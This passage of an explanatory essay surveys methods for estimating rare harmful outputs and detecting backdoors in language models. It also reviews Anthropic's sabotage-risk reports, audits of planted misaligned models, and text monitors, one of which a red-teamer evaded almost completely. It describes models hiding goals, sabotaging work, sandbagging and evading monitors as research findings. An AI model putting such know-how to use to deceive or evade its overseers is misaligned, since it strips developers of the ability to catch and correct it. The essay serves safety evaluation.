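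The splitting method's upward bias is probably a side effect of treating activations as independent when they aren't, and it might not go the same way in another model or for another kind of failure. The method is therefore not reliably the safer choice, though it seems to be here. The reference answers are also imprecise at the low end. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in 2³² samples, so the measured rate has a standard error of about 48 per cent of its expected value. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimator is not a method for certifying safety.

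### Rare harmful answers from larger models

Wu and Hilton's models always choose the most likely token, so only the input varies. In normal use, a language model also chooses tokens partly at random, and it may refuse a request thousands of times before complying once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models of up to about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to make them comply. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

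Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer by importance sampling. They make the model less likely to refuse by adding a direction to its activations, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They also mix in some of the original model's behaviour so that the sampler can in principle produce any answer the original could. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure probabilities near 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

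Small changes in wording had large effects on these probabilities. For one request, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of giving a harmful answer. The highest estimate among 25 ordinary rewordings was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. An auditor who tested only the original wording would probably see no harmful answer in a billion attempts, while a user who chose that rewording might get one within a thousand.

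The lowest estimates are the hardest to trust, because Angell and colleagues checked their method against only 10,000 random answers per request, which can't confirm a probability far below 10⁻⁴. They also left out requests for which none of those answers were harmful, which with Phi-4 would be nearly three quarters of the requests. They use a language model to judge which answers are harmful, and they warn that a capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge misses.

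Importance sampling needs a suitable unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by sampling only from the original model. The method regularly shifts the remaining samples towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

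### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to many thousands

A developer also needs to know what will happen on queries that nobody has tested. A few queries often account for much of the risk.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score:

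−ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

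In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues looked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-case probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the worst case 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They highlight this difference because underestimates can make developers feel safe when they aren't.

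The tests extended forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000 and always drew the later queries from the same source as the earlier ones. Real attackers change their queries when old ones stop working, and the paper didn't test how accurate the forecasts are in that case.

### Why triggers are harder to estimate

Unlike most events in these experiments, a backdoor can depend on an input that someone deliberately made hard to find. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and an unknown trigger causes 99 per cent of the failures while familiar tricks cause the rest. A sampler that finds only the familiar tricks will return about 10⁻⁸, the estimate with a cost of 94 in the earlier example. An auditor who runs the sampler once will almost certainly get this low estimate. Importance sampling is unbiased, which means its errors average out over many runs, but here that depends on the tiny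 share of runs that find the trigger and return a huge estimate.

Activation extrapolation could fail for a similar reason. If part of the network responds only to the trigger, that part doesn't vary across the samples, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from there. The straight line that Jones and colleagues fit doesn't help either, because a trigger raises risk suddenly rather than continuing a smooth trend.

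Wu and Hilton suggest testing for a model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training. An auditor would choose a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If the trigger is a string of 20 random letters and the inputs are random strings of that length, she would have to distinguish a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁹ from zero. She would also need a very strict definition of catastrophe, because accidental failures that counted as catastrophes would probably be far more common than the trigger.

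### Turning a circuit explanation into a proof

An estimated failure rate can be far too low without any sign of error. A correct proof removes this risk for whatever it covers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a circuit to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

Their method resembles an ablation test, but it sets the unexplained parts of the model to whatever values would do the most damage, rather than to an average or to their values on another prompt. They call this "pessimal ablation". The proof counts an input as correct only if the model would still get it right under this ablation, so it can count an input as wrong even when the real model gets it right.

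If researchers overlook a part of the model that matters only on rare inputs, an ordinary circuit test that uses mean ablation may not reveal the mistake. The proof's bound allows for the most harm the overlooked part could do, so the mistake lowers the guaranteed accuracy. This can cause a false alarm, but it can't hide a failure.

Gross and colleagues tried this on a toy task in which a model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 models, each with one layer and a single attention head, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. In their explanation, the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most.

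The team wrote 102 kinds of proof that use different amounts of this explanation. The longest runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that combine them. The shortest proofs use more of the explanation to treat many cases together. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

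| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group cases using the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Group cases, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify two of the model's matrices, with crude error limits | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about one four-millionth of the calculations and still guarantees an accuracy of over 95 per cent. However, this proof produces many false alarms. It allows for up to 790,000 errors across the 16.8 million inputs, while the average model makes about 13,000.

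The guaranteed accuracy can also be used to test the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be better for models in which the preference for larger numbers accounted for more of the attention pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods, and concluded that compact proofs are promising. Auditors probably have an even better reason to want them, which is that the guarantee can understate a model's accuracy but not overstate it.

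### Small errors that add up

Worst-case errors accumulate, which is a key obstacle to shorter proofs. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each of size 1, add up in a network. If their signs are random, the total is typically around 100, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 10,000.

This happened even in the one-layer models. The matrix that controls attention is almost entirely a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest adds little error. But that matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel, which would make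 the problem much worse in models with many layers.

One response they suggest is to replace the worst case with a typical case and accept a heuristic argument instead of a proof. Wu and Hilton's splitting method is an early attempt at this, since it assumes that two parts of an activation are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Wilson Wu and colleagues that estimates the outputs of wide, randomly initialised networks without sampling, sometimes more accurately than sampling does. But a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low, so it lacks the guarantee that makes proofs attractive for certification. If a backdoor violates the independence assumption, the estimate can again be too low.

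### A high average still leaves room for a trigger

Even a tight bound on average accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. A model that is wrong on only one input of the toy task has an accuracy of 99.999994 per cent, so the proof would have to guarantee more than that to exclude a single bad input. For inputs of 20 random letters, the guaranteed error rate would have to be below 5 × 10⁻²⁹.

The proofs contain more information than the average, however, because they show that particular inputs or groups of inputs are safe. In principle, a developer could let the model answer only those inputs and send the rest elsewhere. In the toy task, the developer would turn away up to 4.7 per cent of inputs, most of which the model would have got right. For a language model, someone would also have to define a safe answer precisely, which is much harder than defining "the largest of four numbers".

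Some newer work seeks guarantees for every input in a limited set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies provable guarantees to automatic circuit discovery in vision models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does something similar for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, related networks that approximate one of the model's calculations instead of rebuilding its activations.

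Ladner and Althoff first show how easily features change. In one example, an auditor reads features about growing a pathogen and blocks a request. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor allows the request. They also compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the SAE's overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was only 0.27, or eight to nine shared features. For the Gemma 2 2B SAE it was 0.62, or about 15 shared features. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction after 21 per cent of these edits.

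Tests like these can only show that the overlap falls at least this far for some edit. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff enclose the activations of many reworded sentences in a continuous region and calculate a limit δ such that

|model's value − imitation's value| ≤ δ

for every number in the activation and every point in the region. The true worst case then lies between the largest difference that an attack can find and the smallest δ that the software can prove. In GPT-2, the limit was below 1 for the SAE in an early layer, about as large as the changes that rewording itself causes. It was much worse in later layers, and so were the differences that attacks found, so the increase wasn't just due to cautious mathematics.

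Training the SAE with these worst cases in mind cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent in one middle layer. But the method could still guarantee only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence across all the rewordings in the region. The regions also come from activations sampled at each layer separately. To cover the whole model, each layer's possible outputs must fit inside the region that the proof covers in the next layer, and in one GPT-2 layer that region was still about five times too small.

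Such a guarantee would help against misses in which an SAE represents a sentence correctly but misrepresents a close paraphrase. It wouldn't cover a trigger that isn't a close paraphrase of any tested sentence. A backdoor might also rely on differences smaller than δ. Ladner and Althoff note that even an accurate SAE may lack a feature for something unsafe.

### When defence against backdoors is possible

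Cryptographic results put some backdoors beyond any efficient inspection, even by someone with full access to the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task, in which the defender only has to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. They describe it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1.
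2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and knows in advance which class of functions it comes from. The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it freely, the original function could look just like a backdoored one, and the defender might do no better than guessing.

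Suppose first that the defender has unlimited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible success rate is then

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

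The defender predicts the answer for the suspicious input from the given function's answers on random inputs. If ε is small, those random inputs almost never trigger the backdoor, so the prediction usually matches the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function's actual answer on the suspicious input.

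A rarer backdoor is harder for an auditor to find by sampling but easier for this defender to handle, because it affects fewer of the samples from which the defender predicts. A neural network with billions of parameters may also have a VC dimension in the billions, so the result would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, a condition that a backdoor with a long random trigger easily meets.

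The game gives misses and false alarms equal weight, but a high success rate still limits both. If δ is now the defender's chance of losing, the miss rate is at most 2δ, because half of the rounds contain a backdoor. A defender who wins 99.9 per cent of the time therefore misses at most 0.2 per cent of triggers.

However, the general strategy takes exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized circuits of logic gates. The attacker uses *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently work out which of several equivalent programs it came from. The backdoored function contains a special rule for the trigger,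 and obfuscation hides this rule even from a defender who has both the program and the trigger.

This result rules out a method that works efficiently on every function a large network could compute, so a general guarantee would need some restriction on how the model was built. The result assumes an attacker who can choose any function in a very broad class and disguise it deliberately. A language model that came out of ordinary training may be much easier to defend.

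Decision trees show how much such a restriction can help. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, each depending on the previous answers, and then gives an output. If all inputs are equally likely, a path with k questions covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose the original tree reaches its output for the trigger after five questions, and the backdoor may change the output for at most one input in a million. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree then needs at least 15 questions, because a shorter path would change the output for too many other inputs.

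The defender can therefore count the questions and flag the input if there are unusually many. This check uses how the tree reaches its answer, so it needs no list of known triggers. Christiano and colleagues prove that it works for trees of moderate size, and it takes no longer than running the tree once. They suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that give the same answer across whole regions of inputs.

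## What developers' safety cases and risk reports do with this evidence

Nobody has a proof or a rare-event estimate that covers a whole commercial language model, so developers have to argue from weaker evidence when they release one. Anthropic has published several detailed arguments of this kind, in which it uses interpretability as one source of support among others, mainly for the claim that a model has no dangerous goal that is active across many situations. It gives no numerical estimate of how likely interpretability is to miss such a goal, only a verbal description. It does publish catch rates for monitors that read a model's text, and some of them are very low.

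### A safety case that rests on interpretability

In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched three arguments that a much more capable model wouldn't sabotage its developer's work. One relies on interpretability. Another relies on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be hostile. The third is that training gave the model no incentive to commit sabotage. Grosse did not present any of them as an official plan.

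The interpretability argument has roughly this form:

1. A model that was planning sabotage would show it in its activations.
2. The developer's tests would recognise that activity, and they found none.
3. The model can't disguise its activations to pass the tests.
4. Exercises with deliberately misaligned models confirm that the tests work.

Grosse assumes in step 3 that a model would need a training signal to learn to disguise its activations, and that doing so without one would take abilities far beyond what is plausible. He notes that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that he has no clear picture of how to do so.

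For step 4, Grosse imagines a game in which a red team trains a model, such as a sleeper agent, to misbehave in one specific context without failing any of the tests. This is a harder test than most of the experiments with planted lies, because the red team is trying to beat the detector. Even so, a record of catching these models would show only that the tests catch the kinds of misbehaviour the red team thought of. Step 2 has the same weakness, since an SAE may have no feature for the relevant activity, or another feature may have absorbed it. Grosse says none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

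### From the pilot report to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's real reports have more in common with the sketches on control and incentives. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It based this on claims that the model was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, was bad at hiding what it was doing, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

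In the pilot report, Anthropic attributes its confidence to the model's limited capabilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It doesn't list interpretability separately. When considering whether the model might be faking its unreliability, Anthropic says that if it had no experience with similar models, it would hope to rely somewhat more on evidence from the model's internals. It gives no numerical estimate of the overall risk, because it doesn't think anyone understands the possible routes to a catastrophe well enough.

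Interpretability has a more visible role in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The second of its four main claims is that an assessment that included interpretability "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A coherent goal here is one that could motivate the model across a wide range of ordinary interactions. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools.

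Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught a coherent goal. Readers could reasonably take "likely" to mean 60 per cent or 90 per cent. If false alarms are rare, a clean result would cut the odds of a hidden goal to about two fifths of their previous value at 60 per cent and to about a tenth at 90 per cent, a fourfold difference in the strength of the evidence.

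Anthropic doesn't think the investigation would be likely to catch misbehaviour that occurs only in particular contexts unless the researchers happened to study those contexts. It expects backdoors from poisoned training data to be especially hard to catch. The rest of its report assumes that some rare misbehaviour may remain undiscovered, so Anthropic relies on monitoring and other safeguards to deal with whatever the assessment missed. This is a sensible way to use a clean result, but it means interpretability helps least with the threat that ordinary testing is also worst at finding.

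Anthropic also claims in the report that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide a coherent goal from the assessment. One piece of evidence is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. When the monitor could read its written reasoning, Opus 4.6 succeeded unnoticed in 18 per cent of attempts. Anthropic infers that a model this poor at secrecy would almost certainly get caught if it had a real hidden goal. That is reasonable if the goal leads to repeated attempts, since three independent attempts would all succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time. The inference is weaker if one attempt is enough, because an 18 per cent chance of success is substantial.

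### What "no evidence" implied for Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had a considerably more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives three possible explanations for why the assessment found no evidence of a coherent hidden goal: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some and hid them, or it has some that didn't show up clearly or often enough during the assessment for anyone to notice.

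Anthropic thinks the first explanation is by far the most likely. It considers deliberate hiding unlikely because the model did poorly on tests of secrecy, but it acknowledges some remaining risk that the assessment never triggered the behaviour. It argues that real use inside the company reduces this risk, because such use probably includes the opportunities for sabotage it worries about. Internal use helps with triggers that occur naturally in a developer's daily work, but not with a secret string that only an attacker knows.

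As a rough measure of how coherent a hidden goal is, Anthropic suggests the share of inputs that set off misaligned computation. This makes it easy to see why a search is much better at finding broad goals than narrow ones. Call the share f, and suppose a search recognises the computation with probability s whenever an input sets it off. If the search covers n independent inputs, the probability that it finds nothing is

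(1 − f × s)ⁿ.

If a search detects a goal on half the inputs where it is active, a goal active on 10 per cent of inputs has a 0.6 per cent chance of escaping a search of 100 inputs. At the same detection rate, a backdoor active on one input in a million has a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping a search of 10,000. The 0.6 per cent figure assumes that failures to detect the goal are independent across inputs. If the search has no feature for the goal, it will miss the goal on every input, however many the researchers examine.

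Anthropic also uses interpretability to make its behavioural tests more realistic. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations that seem to represent "this is a test", suppress them, and run the test again. In Mythos Preview, suppressing them modestly increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

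The limited effects could mean that the model had no misbehaviour to hide, or that it recognised the tests in a way the suppressed directions don't capture. The second would be a missed case for the detector the method relies on. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that this "realism steering" would reliably reveal such hidden misbehaviour, and it did not use the method in its most realistic test sessions.

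### Planted models in Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic has tested its auditing process on models with planted flaws, much as Grosse suggested. These tests cover the whole process or its automated behavioural part, so they don't give a separate miss rate for interpretability. The table combines the results Anthropic lists.

| Planted models | Found |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model, trained to make its hidden flaw hard to discover | 1 of 1 |
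| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models with instructions to behave oddly, audited without human help | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 models with subtle misalignment from realistic training | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to conceal it | 3 of 3 |
| A model that adds bugs to code only after several sessions with the same memory file | 0 of 1 |

Altogether the audits found 15 of 19. The 19 are not random draws from one population, but if they were, the upper 95 per cent limit on the miss rate would be about 42 per cent. The audits found one of the two models whose flaws Anthropic had designed to be particularly hard to find, which may be more informative.

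Anthropic writes that auditing succeeded in all the exercises before the last one. That is generous, because in one of them the automated auditor missed three cases out of ten, including a passive form of sandbagging that Anthropic considers relevant to its risk assessment. The exercises also provide little evidence about false alarms. A human and an automated agent correctly cleared two harmless models in the Sonnet 4.5 exercise, but a brief review in the Sonnet 4 exercise found worrying behaviour in all four comparison models as well, because of how Anthropic had trained them.

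The audit in the last exercise missed the harmful behaviour because the behaviour appeared only after repeated use with one memory file. Neither the audit nor Anthropic's ordinary internal use included that situation. Monitoring of deployed models did detect this model's harmful behaviour, and monitoring of training detected the data that had produced it.

### Catch rates for monitors that read text

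The best numbers in these reports are for language models that monitor other models' text, including their written reasoning. Anthropic tested its main monitor on several kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some results for the version in use in April 2026.

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, with written reasoning | 97% |
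| A hard set of monitoring examples | 87% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy from a human red-teamer | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The 32 per cent figure is somewhat pessimistic, because in real use the monitor runs many times during a long transcript. The zero is more troubling, and came from a three-week exercise in which a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to get past the monitoring. Averaging all the tests would have made the monitor look quite good, even though one strategy defeated it almost every time.

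Anthropic doesn't expect the model to find such strategies by itself, and withholds the details to keep them out of later models' training data. It admits that this is partly security by obscurity.

A second stage then discards 95 per cent of the monitor's flags so that researchers have a manageable number to read. Anthropic describes only one test of this stage for the monitor, in which it kept four of five planted transcripts. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 66 per cent. The second stage makes misses more common because a case has to get through both stages before anyone sees it. If the first stage catches 87 per cent of cases and the second keeps 80 per cent of those, researchers see only about 70 per cent of cases.

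A high catch rate is most reassuring if a misaligned model would give the monitor several chances to catch it. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again. It points out that if a model has many opportunities and the same small probability of attacking at each, the chance that it attacks either never or more than once is at least about 63 per cent.

However, most of that 63 per cent is the roughly 37 per cent chance that the model never attacks. If the model does attack, there is about a 58 per cent chance that it attacks exactly once, and a lower attack probability would raise that chance. So under Anthropic's assumptions, the monitor would often have only one chance to catch the model.

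### Low risk because of limited capabilities

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It suspected that other similar behaviour remained undetected.

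METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That track record is useful evidence about frequent, obvious failures but not about rare triggers, and developers can't have it when they first decide whether to release a model.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report itself, *Risk Report* (2026), treats pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", and the first limitation it lists is that this may be wrong.

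These claims depend on each other, so a single mistake could weaken several of them. If the model is much better at secrecy than Anthropic believes, it could also have passed the alignment assessment and avoided the monitors.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

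If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the low risk is no evidence that the search for misalignment works. A model that can't do much damage is low-risk whether or not the search would have found a hidden goal. Limited capability also becomes a weaker argument for low risk as models improve. The pilot report could rely on the model's struggles with tasks of more than tens of minutes. By April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to do everything its sabotage scenarios required, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. That left Anthropic with the narrower argument that the model couldn't do these things secretly and reliably.

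METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a comparable assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It focuses on the risk of "rogue deployments" of AI agents inside these companies, which is only one of the six routes to harm in Anthropic's April report.

### Can interpretability show that a danger is absent?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could become a reliable test of AI models, like a medical scan, and hoped that it would detect most problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the critique of deception detectors by Smith and colleagues, argued the same year that interpretability can't reliably show that a model is free of deception, because researchers can't be sure they haven't missed something. He still wants developers to use it as one of several layers of protection.

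These positions are closer than they sound. A scan that found 90 per cent of hidden problems would largely fulfil Amodei's hope, but it wouldn't justify saying that a particular model has none. The main disagreement is about how well anyone could know the scan's miss rate. Unlike doctors, who eventually learn which patients had the disease, an auditor who clears a backdoored model may never find out. Anthropic's reports so far are closer to Nanda's position, since they use interpretability alongside other evidence and don't claim that it is sufficient on its own.

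The argument for layers runs into the problem of shared failures that Butler and Finelli studied in software. Suppose two methods each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, and a developer investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. The chance that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + ρ × 0.16 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the methods jointly miss 4 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 12 per cent. If they always miss the same models, ρ is 1 and the second method adds nothing, so they still miss 20 per cent. (They could also do better than 4 per cent, if each was particularly good at catching what the other missed.)

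Adding layers doesn't help catch dangerous models that every layer misses. The table compares independent layers with layers that all miss the same 5 per cent of dangerous models and are independent on the rest. In both cases, each layer misses 20 per cent of dangerous models in total.

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
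| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

With five layers, someone who assumes independence would underestimate the risk of a miss by a factor of more than 150.

Test inputs are an obvious source of shared blind spots. A probe, an SAE and a behavioural test may work in completely different ways, but they will all miss a backdoor if they run on the same prompts and none contains the trigger. The audit missed Anthropic's planted model with the memory file, but monitors that used other data, from training and from use, caught it. One example can't establish a correlation, but it is a reason to prefer safety layers that use different inputs over several methods that analyse the same ones.

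To measure the benefit of a second layer, a developer should test it on the cases that the first layer missed. The 4 per cent figure is justified if the second layer catches 80 per cent of those, but an 80 per cent catch rate on all cases is not enough. The developer should also report the combined false alarm rate. If each layer flags 5 per cent of sound models and their false alarms are independent, together they flag almost 10 per cent.

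### What a clean result should come with

A report that a search found nothing should first specify which threat the search was meant to detect. "No goal that is active in most situations" and "no backdoor" are very different claims, and Anthropic's reports distinguish them well.

The developer should next report the detector's miss rate for that threat, with an upper confidence limit. For instance, a detector might miss 2 of 299 planted backdoors that the developer hadn't used for tuning, which gives an upper 95 per cent limit of about 2.1 per cent for backdoors of that kind. The developer should give separate figures for different kinds and include the worst result from any red team. It should also say whether it has trained the model against the detector, because such training could teach the model to avoid detection without removing the danger. Anthropic says that it doesn't train against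 monitoring of activations. It disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes.

Developers also have to state which inputs their search covered, and they can get this wrong without noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found the missing set only while collecting material for METR.

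Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but by itself it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 per cent, and the researchers already knew what these incidents looked like.

Finally, a report should state the threshold for raising an alarm and the number of false alarms the developer accepts. The miss rate must be measured at that same threshold. The table shows how much of this information appears in Anthropic's published accounts of three methods.

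| | Interpretability, Opus 4.6 | Realism steering, Mythos Preview | Text monitors, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Dangerous goals active in many contexts | Misbehaviour that a model avoids when it recognises a test | Misaligned actions in internal use |
| Miss rate | In words only | None | Yes, for each test set |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | None | None | None |
| Inputs covered | Only in general terms | Kinds of test, with one important gap | Share of each kind of traffic |
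| Threshold | None | None | No numerical threshold |
| False alarms accepted | None | None | Share of traffic flagged, and about 50 transcripts a week for human review |

Anthropic can produce most of these figures when it has a fixed detector and a set of known cases. An open-ended investigation by experts is harder to score, but the developer could score one by giving the same team several planted models and several harmless ones, without saying which are which, and allowing the usual number of weeks.

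Publishing a detector's threshold and gaps in coverage could help an attacker design a backdoor to avoid detection, and a later model could learn the same details from its training data. Outside reviewers can check such details without publishing them. For the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. A reviewer who could run the detector on models in which she had planted backdoors could confirm the miss rate directly, and the public would need to see only the result.
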